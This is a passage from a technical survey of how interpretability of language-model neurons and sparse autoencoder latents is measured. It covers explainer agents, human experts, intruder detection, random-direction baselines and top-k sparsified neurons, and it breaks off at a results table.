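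The best descriptions in this test tend to be very specific. For one latent, GPT-4o mini's description was "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions", and a text written from it did not activate the latent. The fine-tuned explainer named the Dart programming language and some of its libraries, and a text about these activated the latent more strongly than any passage on record.

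But a generative test can't show that a description leaves out one of a neuron's meanings. The invented neuron from the previous section is active in legal citations and in recipes. Texts written from the description "legal citations" would activate it every time, so the description would get a perfect score. Polysemantic neurons would therefore score much better in a comparison of bases by generative accuracy than in one by detection.

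### Agents and human experts

People who study a unit by hand usually read passages, guess what the unit responds to, write sentences to test the guess, and revise it. Several groups have built agents, programs in which a language model does the same. The agent in *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) starts with four candidate explanations, writes a test sentence for each, measures the activation, and accepts, rejects or revises the candidate. Neuronpedia described one latent as responding to negative contractions with "n't". The agent tried "won't" and "don't", got no activation, and narrowed the description to "can't".

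Han and colleagues used GPT-5 for both the agent and the ordinary one-shot descriptions, and tested ten latents per layer in four layers of each of three models. Averaged over these twelve layers, the agent raised generative accuracy from 0.30 to 0.59. Predictive accuracy, which measures how well a description predicts activations on new text, rose only from 0.64 to 0.71. The larger gain in generative accuracy is to be expected, since the agent spends its search writing sentences to activate the latent.

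In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) had an agent revise a one-shot description up to four times, then ranked all the versions on seven measures. A revision ranked first for 79% of latents with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. Both figures are close to the 80% expected by chance if the original and four revisions were equally good. With the weaker GPT-4o mini, a revision ranked first for only 64% of latents. The original ranked first for the other 36%, almost twice the 20% expected by chance, so the typical revision was probably worse than the original.

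In 2026, Parkhamchuk and Payne compared how an agent, the standard pipeline of Paulo and colleagues, and human experts described the same 27 latents of an SAE on Gemma 2 2B. The experts could test their own prompts and strengthen a latent to see how the model's output changed. Claude Haiku 4.5 did all the automated explaining and scoring.

| Source of the descriptions | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
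|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Standard pipeline | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

Their summary gives 58% for the experts, 82% for the agent and 84% for the pipeline. The first number is a detection score, while the other two are averages over three scores. The comparable figure for the experts is about 68%, which is still far below both.

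The experts' instructions may explain much of this, since they asked for descriptions that covered weak activations, edge cases and any effect on the model's output. For one latent, the pipeline's description, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% in detection. The expert's description also covered "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59%. A competent scorer should not do so much worse with a description that includes the simpler one. Parkhamchuk and Payne suspect that qualifications confuse the scorer. For another latent, the expert wrote that it anticipates a next token related to applications. This scored 55%, compared with 85.5% for the pipeline's description of input patterns, because describing effects doesn't improve a detection score.

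Parkhamchuk and Payne see weak evidence here that the latents themselves limit how high the scores can go. The agent and the pipeline tended to score poorly on the same latents (their scores had a correlation of 0.81), and both did worse on latents whose activity is spread over many different tokens. But a simple script that tried several styles of description and kept the highest-scoring one beat both, so neither had reached such a limit. If the experts' descriptions are better, as Parkhamchuk and Payne judge by their own criteria, the scorer is also limiting the scores.

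In Choi and colleagues' project, the expert could watch the score and scored close to the machine. People seem to score far below it mainly when they write for readers instead of the scorer. This is awkward for the view that a score measures a fact about the unit, because a more careful account of the same unit can lower the score by almost 40 points.

### Several descriptions for one neuron

The standard pipeline produces one concise description per neuron, which puts neurons with several meanings at a disadvantage. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, give each unit five descriptions instead. They collect 1,000 passages from the top 1% by average activation, sort them by topic into five clusters, and have a language model describe each cluster. To score a description, they generate texts that fit it. The score is the probability that one of these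 texts activates the unit more than an ordinary text does, so 0.5 is chance.

For neurons of GPT-2 XL, the best of the five descriptions scored 0.85 on average, while the single descriptions from OpenAI's project scored 0.64. However, taking the best of five raises the score even when the descriptions are worthless. When Kopf and colleagues gave each neuron descriptions written for other neurons, the best of five still scored 0.65, and the average one scored 0.52. The fair comparison is between these scores and the method's own, which were 0.85 for the best description and 0.65 for the average one. The method does find real patterns, but much of its apparent advantage over a single description comes from choosing the best of five.

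Neither number measures whether the five descriptions together cover everything the neuron responds to. The best-of-five score is based on only one of them, and the average would be just as high if all five described the same meaning.

For SAE latents in two other models, the best of five scored only 0.57 and 0.54. Kopf and colleagues conclude that neurons give more reliable interpretations than SAE latents, the reverse of the usual ranking. But they compared neurons and latents in different models, and their sampling may not suit latents. The 1,000 passages are spread evenly over the top 1%, so a latent active in only 0.2% of passages would be inactive in about 800 of them, and some clusters might contain hardly any activity to describe.

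Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, split the neuron itself. They take the 100 images that activate neuron $k$ of an image classifier most strongly, and for each image they estimate how much every neuron $i$ in the layer below contributed:

$$R_i = A_i\,\frac{\partial A_k}{\partial A_i},$$

where $A$ denotes activation. They then cluster the images by these contributions and treat each cluster as a "virtual" neuron. In this way they separated one neuron into a part for lipstick and a part for wild boar. Their evidence that the parts are more interpretable comes from CLIP, a network that places similar images close together, and not from people.

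A virtual neuron keeps the direction of the original neuron but has a new activation rule. It is active only if the original neuron is active and the contributions from lower layers resemble those in its cluster. So Dreyer and colleagues have built two new units rather than described the same unit twice, and they used information that the neuron's activation doesn't contain.

Is a neuron with three accurate descriptions less interpretable than three latents with one each? If interpretability means that we can predict a unit's activity from the text, it need not be. With the single description "legal citations", the invented neuron scored 0.775. Adding "recipes" covers the rest of its activity. If each description wrongly accepts a different 5% of the inactive passages, the balanced accuracy becomes

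$$\tfrac12(1.00 + 0.90) = 0.95,$$

slightly more than the 0.925 of the latent with one meaning. In this example, the gap came entirely from allowing only one description.

We can infer less about the text from the neuron than from a latent with one meaning. If the neuron's three meanings are equally common, knowing that it is active leaves $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits of uncertainty about which one is present, while an active latent leaves none. Other neurons may resolve this uncertainty. The network must rely on them if it treats the three cases differently, because the neuron adds a multiple of the same vector to the MLP's output in every case.

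The length of an explanation must also be limited, since a long enough list could describe any unit. Paulo and colleagues point out that current scores don't account for length. A limit per unit would be unfair to neurons, because SAEs have many more units. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in each layer, and Paulo and colleagues scored an SAE with 262,000 latents on the output of one of its MLPs. One sentence per latent is as much text as 18 sentences per neuron. If three or four sentences were enough for most neurons, the complete description of the layer would be shorter in the neuron basis.

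### Finding the intruder

Paulo and Belrose remove the description. Their main method, intruder detection, adapts a test in which people look for the word that doesn't belong in a list. For each trial, they choose one tenth of a latent's activation range and draw four 32-token passages from it. They add one passage, the intruder, that activates other latents but not this one. Delimiters mark the active tokens in the four passages and an equal number of random tokens in the intruder. A person or a language model then tries to pick out the intruder. The latent's score is the share of correct answers, averaged over the ten activation levels. Random guessing would score 20%.

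Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 56 latents from four SAEs, all trained on SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model. They were right 65% of the time overall and 78% on the strongest activations. They scored above 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on about one in seven.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually scored lower than the humans but ranked the latents similarly, with a correlation of 0.84. The small Llama 3.1 8B was right only 27% of the time, and its scores had a correlation of 0.64 with the human ones. So this method also needs a capable judge, even though it doesn't use explanations.

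The correlation between the model's intruder scores and fuzzing scores was 0.74 across 56 latents (95% confidence interval roughly 0.59 to 0.84), which suggests that writing a description doesn't change the ranking of latents very much. The two tests share the activation rule and the marked tokens, among other things, so both could be biased towards the same latents.

In a variation, all five passages activate the latent, and the intruder differs only in how strongly it does so. If a latent is simply on or off and has a single meaning, the intruder should be impossible to identify, and accuracy should be close to the 20% expected from guessing. But when the intruder came from the weakest tenth and the other passages from the strongest, Llama 3.1 70B was right 51% of the time. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most of the latents cannot both be on-or-off and have a single meaning. With a strong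 intruder among weak passages, accuracy fell to about 13%, worse than guessing, perhaps because a strong, clear example among vague ones looks like the one that belongs.

The study included no neurons, so it does not compare bases. We can still work out how a polysemantic neuron would fare. Suppose a neuron is active equally often in three unrelated kinds of passage, and an ideal judge groups similar passages together and guesses among those left on their own. There are $3^4 = 81$ equally likely ways to assign kinds to the four active passages:

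- In 21 of them, every active passage has a partner, so only the intruder is left alone and the judge is right.
- In 24, three passages are of one kind and the fourth is alone, so the judge has to choose between two.
- In 36, two passages match and two are alone, so the judge has to choose between three.

The expected accuracy is

$$\frac{21 + 24\cdot\tfrac12 + 36\cdot\tfrac13}{81} = \frac{45}{81} \approx 0.56 .$$

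Three latents with one meaning each would score 100%. If the judge had the neuron's three descriptions, the neuron would also score 100%, provided the intruder fits none of them. Intruder detection avoids the explainer's quirks, but it is stricter about polysemantic units than a test that allows several descriptions.

### Comparing examples by their embeddings

The second method of Paulo and Belrose, example embedding scoring, replaces the judge with a small model that turns each passage into a vector. Let $E^+$ hold the vectors of $N$ active passages from one activation level, and $E^-$ those of $N$ inactive passages. Take one more active passage, with vector $q_+$, and one more inactive passage, with vector $q_-$. Then compute

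$$\Delta_+ = \frac1N\Big(\sum_{e\in E^+}\cos(q_+,e)-\sum_{e\in E^-}\cos(q_+,e)\Big),$$

$$\Delta_- = \frac1N\Big(\sum_{e\in E^-}\cos(q_-,e)-\sum_{e\in E^+}\cos(q_-,e)\Big),$$

where $\cos(q,e)$ is the dot product divided by the two lengths. Each $\Delta$ is positive if the extra passage is more like its own group than the other. After repeating this for many draws, one can calculate how often an active passage looks more like the active group than an inactive passage does. This frequency is the score, and 0.5 is chance.

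The method is fast, but its correlation with human intruder scores is only 0.48. Paulo and Belrose suspect that the small model doesn't process the delimiters correctly and compares whole passages, when the relevant part is often a particular token. A unit that responds to a topic would then score better than one that responds to a punctuation mark, even if people found both obvious. This could distort a comparison between two bases if one contains more topic units.

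The idea comes from vision research. In the forced-choice test of Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, as Paulo and Belrose describe it, people see two images and pick the one that strongly activates a unit of an image network. According to the title of their 2020 paper, natural example images explain activations better than feature visualisations, which are synthetic images made to excite a unit. So the kind of explanation makes a difference for people as well as for language models. A 2023 paper by Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel applies this line of work to larger networks, and its title states that scale alone does not improve interpretability. These papers compare explanations and networks, not bases. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel have since proposed a way to measure interpretability without human subjects.

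### Whether the meaning must fit in a sentence

Paulo and Belrose take their 65% accuracy as support for their view that an intuitive grasp of a unit's pattern is enough. But they may well have put each pattern into words before choosing. The result shows that nobody needs to supply a description, but it doesn't show that people can recognise patterns they can't describe.

Better evidence would be a latent with a high intruder score that neither people nor models can describe well. A correlation of 0.74 is consistent with such latents existing, but also with ordinary failures of the explainer. For example, Parkhamchuk and Payne found a latent that the standard pipeline had described as "short substrings", although "tokens ending in 'u'" would have been short and correct. Kopf and colleagues suggest more promising candidates, such as complex syntactic structures and steps of an algorithm,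 which may be hard to put into ordinary language.

Written descriptions of units are useful in practice. Choi and colleagues use theirs to search hundreds of thousands of neurons for those relevant to a question, which they couldn't do with unwritten intuitions. A written description also lets a second person check what the first thinks the unit does. But that doesn't mean a unit without a short description is unintelligible.

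When comparing bases, it matters whether patterns that are easy to recognise but hard to describe are more common among neurons or latents. If they are more common among neurons, requiring a written description lowers the neurons' scores even though people understand them. One could test this by giving people the intruder task for neurons and latents from the same layer. The intruders would have to come from a common pool of passages, because otherwise the choice of basis would also affect how hard they are to spot.

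## Random directions as a baseline

Replacing a basis's directions with random ones tests more directly whether the basis matters. One can make a random direction by drawing each coordinate from a normal distribution and scaling the resulting vector to length one. If random directions score as well as a layer's own coordinates under the same procedure, the scores are no evidence that the coordinates are special. Two early tests of this kind, both on image classifiers, led to opposite conclusions.

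### Two tests on image classifiers

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, ran held-out images through a network and recorded one layer's activation vector $\phi(x)$ for each image $x$. For a direction $v$, they then looked for the images with the largest projections:

$$x' = \arg\max_{x}\,\langle \phi(x), v\rangle .$$

If $v$ is the $i$-th axis, the images whose activations lie furthest along $v$ are those with the highest values of the $i$-th coordinate. "Intriguing properties of neural networks" compared such axes with random choices of $v$ in a network that recognises handwritten digits and in AlexNet, a classifier of photographs.

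The top images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as those for a single coordinate. In the digit network, one coordinate seemed to respond to a round stroke at the top or a straight stroke at the bottom, and one random direction seemed to respond to a straight stroke at the top or a round stroke at the bottom. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning lies in the space rather than in the individual coordinates. But they judged the images by eye, printed a few examples, and didn't count how often each kind of direction produced a coherent set. They also acknowledged that top images don't explain how a network behaves on other inputs.

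Four years later, in *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues replaced the visual judgement with a count. The layers they studied produce a grid of activation vectors, one for each location in the image, and a channel is one coordinate of these vectors. For each channel $k$, they chose a threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all locations in a large image collection. Let $M_k$ be the set of locations above the threshold, and $L_c$ the set of locations that carry a label for concept $c$. The match between the channel and the concept is the intersection over union,

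$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{|M_k \cap L_c|}{|M_k \cup L_c|},$$

computed over all the relevant images together. A channel counts as a detector of its best-matching concept if this number exceeds 0.04, and the layer's score is the number of different concepts that have a detector. There were 1,197 concepts to choose from.

The IoU threshold of 0.04 is low. If $M_k$ and $L_c$ are equally large and share a fraction $p$ of their locations, the IoU is $p/(2-p)$, which exceeds 0.04 once $p$ is above about 8%. They would share only 0.5% by chance, so a match is still well above chance, but a dog "detector" may be active mostly on other things.

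Bau, Zhou and colleagues scored the 256 channels in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places. They applied a random rotation $Q$ to the activation vectors and scored the 256 new coordinates in the same way. The rotated coordinates had detectors for 80% fewer concepts. Smaller rotations in the same direction caused smaller losses. Zhou and colleagues later repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on places and one on objects, and the number of concepts with detectors fell in both.

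The rotation doesn't remove any information, because the rest of the network could undo it. Zhou and colleagues retrained the upper layers from scratch and reached 51.7% accuracy on rotated activations and 51.9% on unrotated ones. A network can therefore work almost equally well in either basis, even though far fewer coordinates match concepts in the rotated one.

This is good evidence that the basis matters, because the same activation rule made every channel and every rotated coordinate active at 0.5% of locations, so a difference in sparsity cannot explain the drop. The size of the drop is harder to interpret because the score counts each concept once, so a rotated layer would also lose points if many of its coordinates matched the same few concepts. In addition, people rated the method's labels only for channels, not for rotated coordinates. They accepted 71% of its labels for the interpretable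 channels of this layer, compared with 91% for labels written by people.

How a network is trained seems to matter too. Zhou and colleagues trained another AlexNet with batch normalisation, which standardises each channel's activations during training. Its accuracy was 50.5%, against about 50.0% without batch normalisation, but its channels matched noticeably fewer concepts. They suspect that batch normalisation makes it easier for training to rotate the axes.

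### How both results can be right

Szegedy and colleagues tested whether the inputs with the largest projections onto a direction have something in common. Bau, Zhou and colleagues tested whether a direction is active where a concept is present and only there. A direction that passes the first test can easily fail the second.

Zhou and colleagues, for example, searched a rotated layer for the coordinate that best matched the concept "head". The coordinate's top images looked highly consistent, but its IoU over the whole image collection was lower than that of the best single channel. Someone who had seen only the top images would have had no reason to prefer the channel.

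Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert reported in *Feature Visualization* (2017) that their experience was broadly consistent with both results. According to a passage quoted in the blog post *Link/Paper*, random directions often seemed interpretable to them, but less often than the coordinates did. This suggests a difference of degree, which a few rows of images would probably not reveal.

### Meanings that change with the dataset

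Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found that the top examples can also be misleading about what a single coordinate does. BERT is a language model that turns a sentence into vectors. The researchers took the final layer's 768-coordinate vector for a special token at the start of each sentence, and sorted sentences from four datasets by the value of one coordinate.

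For coordinate 221, the top sentences from a collection of Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia mostly described historical events, introduced by a date. Those from a collection of novels described characters taking an object out of a pocket or briefcase. Each set had a clear pattern, so anyone who had used only one dataset would have written a confident description.

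To find out how common this is, Bolukbasi and colleagues had annotators look for a shared property in sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the top ten sentences for a coordinate, the top ten for a random direction, or ten random sentences. Annotators knew which dataset a set came from, but not whether it contained top sentences or random ones. Two people judged each set.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed | Average number of sentences in a pattern |
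|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a coordinate | 25 | 80% | 8% | 6.80 |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 6.89 |
| Random choice | 29 | 14% | 38% | 5.05 |

People sometimes see patterns in random sentences, but far too rarely to account for the patterns in the top ten. Results for the coordinates and the random directions were almost equal. But with so few sets, the difference between them has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way, so the comparison could have missed a moderate advantage for the coordinates.

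There is also less reason here than in AlexNet to expect individual coordinates to be more interpretable than random directions. The coordinates that Bolukbasi and colleagues call neurons are in the output of a transformer layer, not the hidden layer of an MLP, and no elementwise nonlinearity acts on them. The result is therefore evidence about how easily people find patterns in top examples, but little evidence about MLP neurons.

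Bolukbasi and colleagues offer three explanations. First, the datasets occupy different regions of the space, and a linear classifier could tell them apart with high accuracy. Second, sentences with similar meanings lie close together, so the top sentences may just be neighbours. Third, annotators can be too eager to find patterns. Individual annotators reported between 0.56 and 1.6 patterns per set.

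They tested the second explanation by comparing the distances among a direction's top sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours. The overlap between the two distributions averaged 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for directions without one. This difference supports the explanation, but both overlaps are low on a scale that goes up to 1, so it is unclear how much of the effect the explanation accounts for. A few outlying sentences also filled many of the top positions. In the Quora data, the most distant 1% of sentences filled 48% of them, although the illusion persisted without these sentences.

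Some of the patterns were real. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided each dataset into five equal groups by the value of a coordinate and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. For about 1.6% of coordinate-word pairs, the frequency changed steadily in the same direction in all four datasets. This would almost never happen if the groups were in random order. But they did not run the test on random directions, so it doesn't show that the coordinates are better.

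### Why top examples look coherent

A simplified case shows how strong the effect of neighbours can be. Suppose a layer's activation vectors form 1,000 clusters, each containing the vectors for 1,000 passages of one kind, such as recipes or legal citations. We project all the vectors onto a random direction. The projected cluster centres follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and the passages within each cluster vary around their centre with standard deviation 0.1.

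The highest of 1,000 draws from this distribution is 3.24 on average, and the second highest is about 0.29 lower, a gap nearly three times the spread within a cluster. The ten highest passages in the top cluster lie above about 3.47, so a passage from the second cluster would have to be more than five standard deviations above its own centre to join them. In this typical case, all top ten passages are of one kind, and the direction seems to have a clear meaning.

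The gap is smaller than 0.1 for roughly three in ten directions. But even when it is 0.1, about 96% of the top ten passages come from the highest cluster.

At lower projections, the passages are more mixed. Around 50 clusters have centres between 0.9 and 1.1, so passages with projections close to 1 are of dozens of unrelated kinds. With a threshold that leaves the direction active on 1% of all passages, about ten kinds remain. The number usually falls to one or two only when a much stricter threshold leaves the direction active on about 0.1% of passages.

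This explains both kinds of result in the experiments. A different dataset has different clusters, and its highest cluster will usually be unrelated to the highest cluster in the first. A direction can also have coherent top examples without matching any concept over its whole range. But if 20 of the clusters were legal texts and a direction followed what they had in common, all 20 would be near the top, and weaker activations would also be on legal texts. To distinguish that direction from a random one, we have to look below the top ten.

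The argument depends on tight clusters. If passages varied as much within clusters as between them, the top ten would come from several clusters. Real activations are messier, with clusters of different sizes and clusters within clusters. Still, the example suggests that a random direction with a strict activation rule could get a good score even if the direction itself was never trained. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that roughly 30% of latents scored above 0.7 in an SAE whose encoder was frozen at random values.

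### The first comparisons in language models

OpenAI searched for directions that GPT-4 could explain well by starting with random directions and changing them to raise their scores. Atkinson and Feucht report that the average score of the resulting directions was higher than about 98.5% of the neurons' scores. This average isn't a baseline for random directions, because the directions were no longer random after the search.

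A proper comparison came in 2023, in a forum post, *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*. It reports early results of the project that led to *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. The researchers trained SAEs on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and compared the latents with four alternatives:

- the layer's own coordinates
- random directions
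- the directions from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions along which the activation vectors vary most
- the directions from independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions whose projections are as far as possible from a normal distribution.

They scored between 40 and 150 units of each kind by simulation. They used OpenAI's mixture of five top and five random fragments, but with GPT-3.5 as the simulator. The unit's activation had to vary within each random fragment.

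In an MLP's hidden layer, the latents scored higher than both the neurons and the random directions. PCA and ICA did no better than the neurons overall, although about the first 30 of the 2,048 principal components tended to be highly interpretable. The researchers took the first components in order, which favours PCA if the first ones are the best, so it is better to sample from the whole basis.

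The scores also depended on GPT-4's choice of words. One latent was active on the symbols for pounds, euros and dollars. GPT-4 described it as responding to the dollar sign, and that description scored 0.38. One that covered all three currencies would probably have scored higher.

### Giving the baselines a threshold

This comparison was not quite even, because neurons and random directions lacked the activation threshold that latents had. A latent has a learned bias, almost always negative, followed by a ReLU, so it is active only when the projection exceeds some positive threshold. This removes much of the interference from other features.

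The researchers tried to even this out by removing the bias from the latents and by giving neurons and random directions a ReLU and a negative bias of proportionate size. With the usual mixture of top and random fragments, the latents' directions without their bias still scored higher than neurons and random directions. Adding a bias to the random directions didn't noticeably improve their scores. On this measure, the advantage seems to come from the learned directions themselves.

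On random fragments alone, the bias perhaps slightly raised the scores of neurons and random directions. Removing it from the latents made them "essentially useless" for predicting activations. The latents' advantage therefore came from pairing a good direction with a threshold that training had fitted to it, not from the direction alone.

A bias of proportionate size is also a rough control, because it doesn't guarantee that units of different kinds are active equally often, and nobody had fitted it to the individual random directions. The threshold in *Network Dissection* was fairer in this respect because it made each direction active at the same share of locations.

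Adding a threshold can also change the test. According to the post, random fragments must contain some activity, so a higher threshold leaves mainly fragments that resemble the top ones. These are harder to tell apart from the top fragments, so the mixed score can fall even if the unit has become easier to interpret. The lack of improvement in random directions therefore doesn't prove that the threshold failed to make them more interpretable.

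### The weak result in the residual stream

In the residual stream, the latents looked disappointing at first because, with mixed fragments, they scored no higher than the stream's own coordinates. The coordinates scored higher than random directions and even the MLP neurons. This is odd, since the architecture gives no clear reason for these coordinates to be special.

When the researchers scored top and random fragments separately, the latents beat every alternative on both. The coordinates had done well on the mixture because some of them stay highly active throughout a fragment, for instance in text made up mostly of numbers. A description such as "numeric values, sequences, and lists" is enough to predict which fragments have high activations, but not how activations differ between tokens within a fragment.

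We can see the effect in a small example. Suppose a unit's activation alternates between 6 and 10 in the top fragments and between 0 and 4 in the random ones. A simulator predicts 8 for every token of a top fragment and 2 for every token of a random one. The variance between the two groups is 9 and the variance within them is 4, so the correlation over the whole mixture is

$$\sqrt{\frac{9}{9+4}} \approx 0.83 .$$

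But the simulator has predicted none of the variation within either group. A latent with a moderate correlation in each group could score higher than this unit on both groups and still score lower on the mixture.

It is fair to worry that the researchers turned to the separate scores only after the main measure had failed to favour their method, but the explanation doesn't depend on which units they hoped would score best. The mixed score is reasonable for learning which topics a unit responds to, and the coordinates did well on it. It can mislead us about which tokens a unit responds to, because it also gives credit for telling whole fragments apart.

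### The published comparison

The latents did better in the paper that followed. Its main comparison used 150 units of each kind from the residual stream of Pythia-70M, scored on mixed fragments. The latents scored far higher than the alternatives in the early layers, about the same as ICA in layer 4, and barely higher than the alternatives in the final layer. On random fragments alone, all the scores were much lower, but the latents still scored highest, especially in the early layers.

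Individual scores vary a lot around the average. Among the first five latents of one layer, one scored 0.55 and another scored −0.11. GPT-4 described the first as responding to "W" and words beginning with it, and the second as "actions performed by a subject or object".

In the post, the residual stream's own coordinates clearly beat random directions on mixed fragments, but in the paper they were no more interpretable than random directions. This may be because the paper set negative activations to zero for both sets of directions, whereas the post mentions a ReLU only for units whose definition included one. If so, the activation rule alone removed a gap between two bases. This is only a guess, since the two studies may also have differed in other ways.

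The paper also tested whether sparsity explained the latents' advantage. For each token, it kept only the $K$ strongest PCA or ICA directions, with $K$ equal to the average number of active latents in an SAE for the same layer. Sparsity accounted for at most a small part of the gap. This control is better than a proportionate bias because it matches the number of active units directly. However, the paper applied it only to PCA and ICA in the residual stream, so it doesn't show how well random directions or MLP neurons would do under the same rule.

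SAEs with fewer latents than the layer has dimensions scored about as well as larger ones. The SAEs' advantage over random directions therefore doesn't require more directions than dimensions, and it isn't evidence of superposition on its own, because a better choice of directions may be enough to explain it.

In the MLP layers, many latents were more interpretable than the neurons, but many others were never active. In an SAE with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half of the latents might be active enough to score. A random direction without a threshold is active about half the time, so it can nearly always be scored. The average score therefore covers only part of the learned basis but nearly all of the random one, though this doesn't make the scored latents any less interpretable.

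The researchers also tested which properties of a unit's activations correlate with a high score. If a direction mixes many independent features, its projections should be roughly normally distributed, like the cluster centres in the example above. If it follows a single rare feature, its projections should instead have a heavy tail of large values. Across latents, measures of skew and of heavy tails correlated at roughly 0.2 with the interpretability score. This fits with ICA being the best of the alternatives, since it looks for such directions. The relationship is weak, and part of it may come from the scoring, because a few very large activations can dominate a correlation.

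### Comparing without descriptions

All of these language-model comparisons depend on people or models finding a pattern. A more recent study, *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026), instead measures whether a unit carries more information about a target than a random direction does. This involves no explainer, so any advantage for the units can't be due to one. The study does not address whether a unit stands for a single interpretable feature.

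The study finds a subtle advantage for the models' own axes. In networks with random weights, this advantage is only slightly above zero, so training seems to produce most of it. The study also discusses why some residual-stream coordinates might be privileged even though no elementwise nonlinearity acts on them. One possibility, left for future work, is that privileged MLP neurons cause this.

The study cites earlier work reporting that the existing axes are much closer to the best possible alignment in image networks and in the parts of the human brain that handle perception. The study suggests that language may rely more than perception does on units that each respond to a mixture of things. If so, the 80% loss in AlexNet is a poor guide to how much a rotation would matter in a language model. A neuron that carries more information than a random direction also needn't have a better description.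 For example, it could carry more information about whether a text is legal and still be just as active on recipes.

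## Neurons made sparse by keeping only the strongest activations

SAE latents differ from neurons in their directions and their activation rule. The rule for latents makes them sparse, whereas neurons are usually dense, with a nonzero value on nearly every token. If latents score higher than neurons on interpretability, either difference could be the reason.

To separate the effect of a unit's direction from the effect of its sparsity, we would need to score dense neurons, sparse neurons, dense learned directions and sparse learned directions (latents). The usual comparison covers only dense neurons and latents. Sparse neurons are the simplest to add. They have the same directions as dense neurons but are zero on most tokens, so comparing the two isolates the effect of sparsity. Comparing sparse neurons with latents comes close to isolating the effect of direction.

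### The top-k rule

Let $a$ be the vector of a layer's $n$ neuron activations on one token, and let $T_k(a)$ be the positions of the $k$ entries with the largest absolute values. The sparsified activations, and the MLP output rebuilt from them, are

$$\tilde a_i = \begin{cases} a_i & \text{if } i \in T_k(a),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases} \qquad \mathrm{MLP}_k(x) = W_2\,\tilde a + b_2 .$$

Suppose a layer has five neurons and $k = 2$. On one token the activations are $(0.1,\ 2.0,\ -0.3,\ 3.0,\ 0.2)$, and the rule turns them into $(0,\ 2.0,\ 0,\ 3.0,\ 0)$. On another token they are $(0.1,\ 2.0,\ -2.5,\ 3.0,\ 0.2)$, and the result is $(0,\ 0,\ -2.5,\ 3.0,\ 0)$. The second neuron's activation is 2.0 on both tokens, but it is set to zero on the second token because the third neuron's activation is larger in magnitude. So whether a sparsified neuron is active depends on the other activations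 in the layer as well as its own.

Ye and colleagues select neurons by absolute value but count a unit as active only where its value is positive. The third neuron is negative on the second token, so it would be kept as one of the two strongest and then counted as inactive. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, avoid this by treating the positive and negative sides of each neuron as separate units.

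With this rule, L0 is $k$, and the average neuron is kept on a fraction $k/n$ of tokens. Individual neurons may be far from this average, since those with typically large activations are kept more often. For $k = 10$ in a layer of Gemma-2-2B with 9,216 neurons, the average is about 0.11% of tokens. Ye and colleagues found that 98.4% of these neurons were active at least once in four million tokens, so the rule doesn't just select the same few neurons every time.

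### A gap that sparsifying left open

Paulo and colleagues scored sparsified neurons with the same pipeline they used for SAE latents. The table gives the median score for each kind of unit, with the interquartile range in brackets.

| Model | Units | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | SAE, 131,000 latents | 0.76 (0.67–0.86) | 0.74 (0.63–0.85) |
| Gemma 2 9B | SAE, 16,000 latents | 0.73 (0.63–0.83) | 0.70 (0.59–0.79) |
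| Gemma 2 9B | neurons, top 32 | 0.62 (0.54–0.70) | 0.59 (0.53–0.64) |
| Gemma 2 9B | neurons, top 256 | 0.59 (0.53–0.65) | 0.57 (0.52–0.62) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SAE on MLP output, 262,000 latents | 0.79 (0.69–0.86) | 0.79 (0.64–0.85) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | neurons, top 32 | 0.55 (0.51–0.62) | 0.53 (0.50–0.59) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | neurons, top 256 | 0.54 (0.49–0.60) | 0.53 (0.50–0.57) |

Paulo and colleagues conclude that making neurons sparser makes them more interpretable, but still far less so than SAE latents. The evidence for the improvement is weak. They give no score for neurons without sparsification, and keeping 32 neurons per token instead of 256 raised the median scores by at most 0.03 and made no difference on Llama's detection test.

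The evidence for the remaining gap is much stronger. On Llama, three quarters of the sparsified neurons had fuzzing scores below 0.62, while three quarters of the MLP latents scored above 0.69. The neurons' median score was 0.55, no higher than that of an SAE with random weights and not much above the 0.51 for descriptions that belong to other latents. By this measure, the description of a typical Llama neuron was almost useless. But Choi and colleagues had much more success with neurons of an instruction-tuned version of the same model when they wrote 25 descriptions of each and kept the best, so the low scores are probably due partly to writing only one description per neuron.

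### A gap that nearly closed

Ye and colleagues used a different test and reached a different conclusion. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) is a set of standard tests for SAEs, one of which is close to detection scoring. An explainer describes a unit, and a scorer then reads 14 new passages and predicts which ones activate it. Ten passages are random, two are those that activate the unit most strongly, and two are sampled so that passages with stronger activations are more likely to be chosen. The score is the share of correct predictions.

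Ye and colleagues applied the test to a middle layer of each of two models, keeping the top 10 neurons per token:

| Units | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons of an untrained network | 0.679 | 0.656 |
| Neurons | 0.710 | 0.751 |
| Neurons, top 10 | 0.772 | 0.807 |
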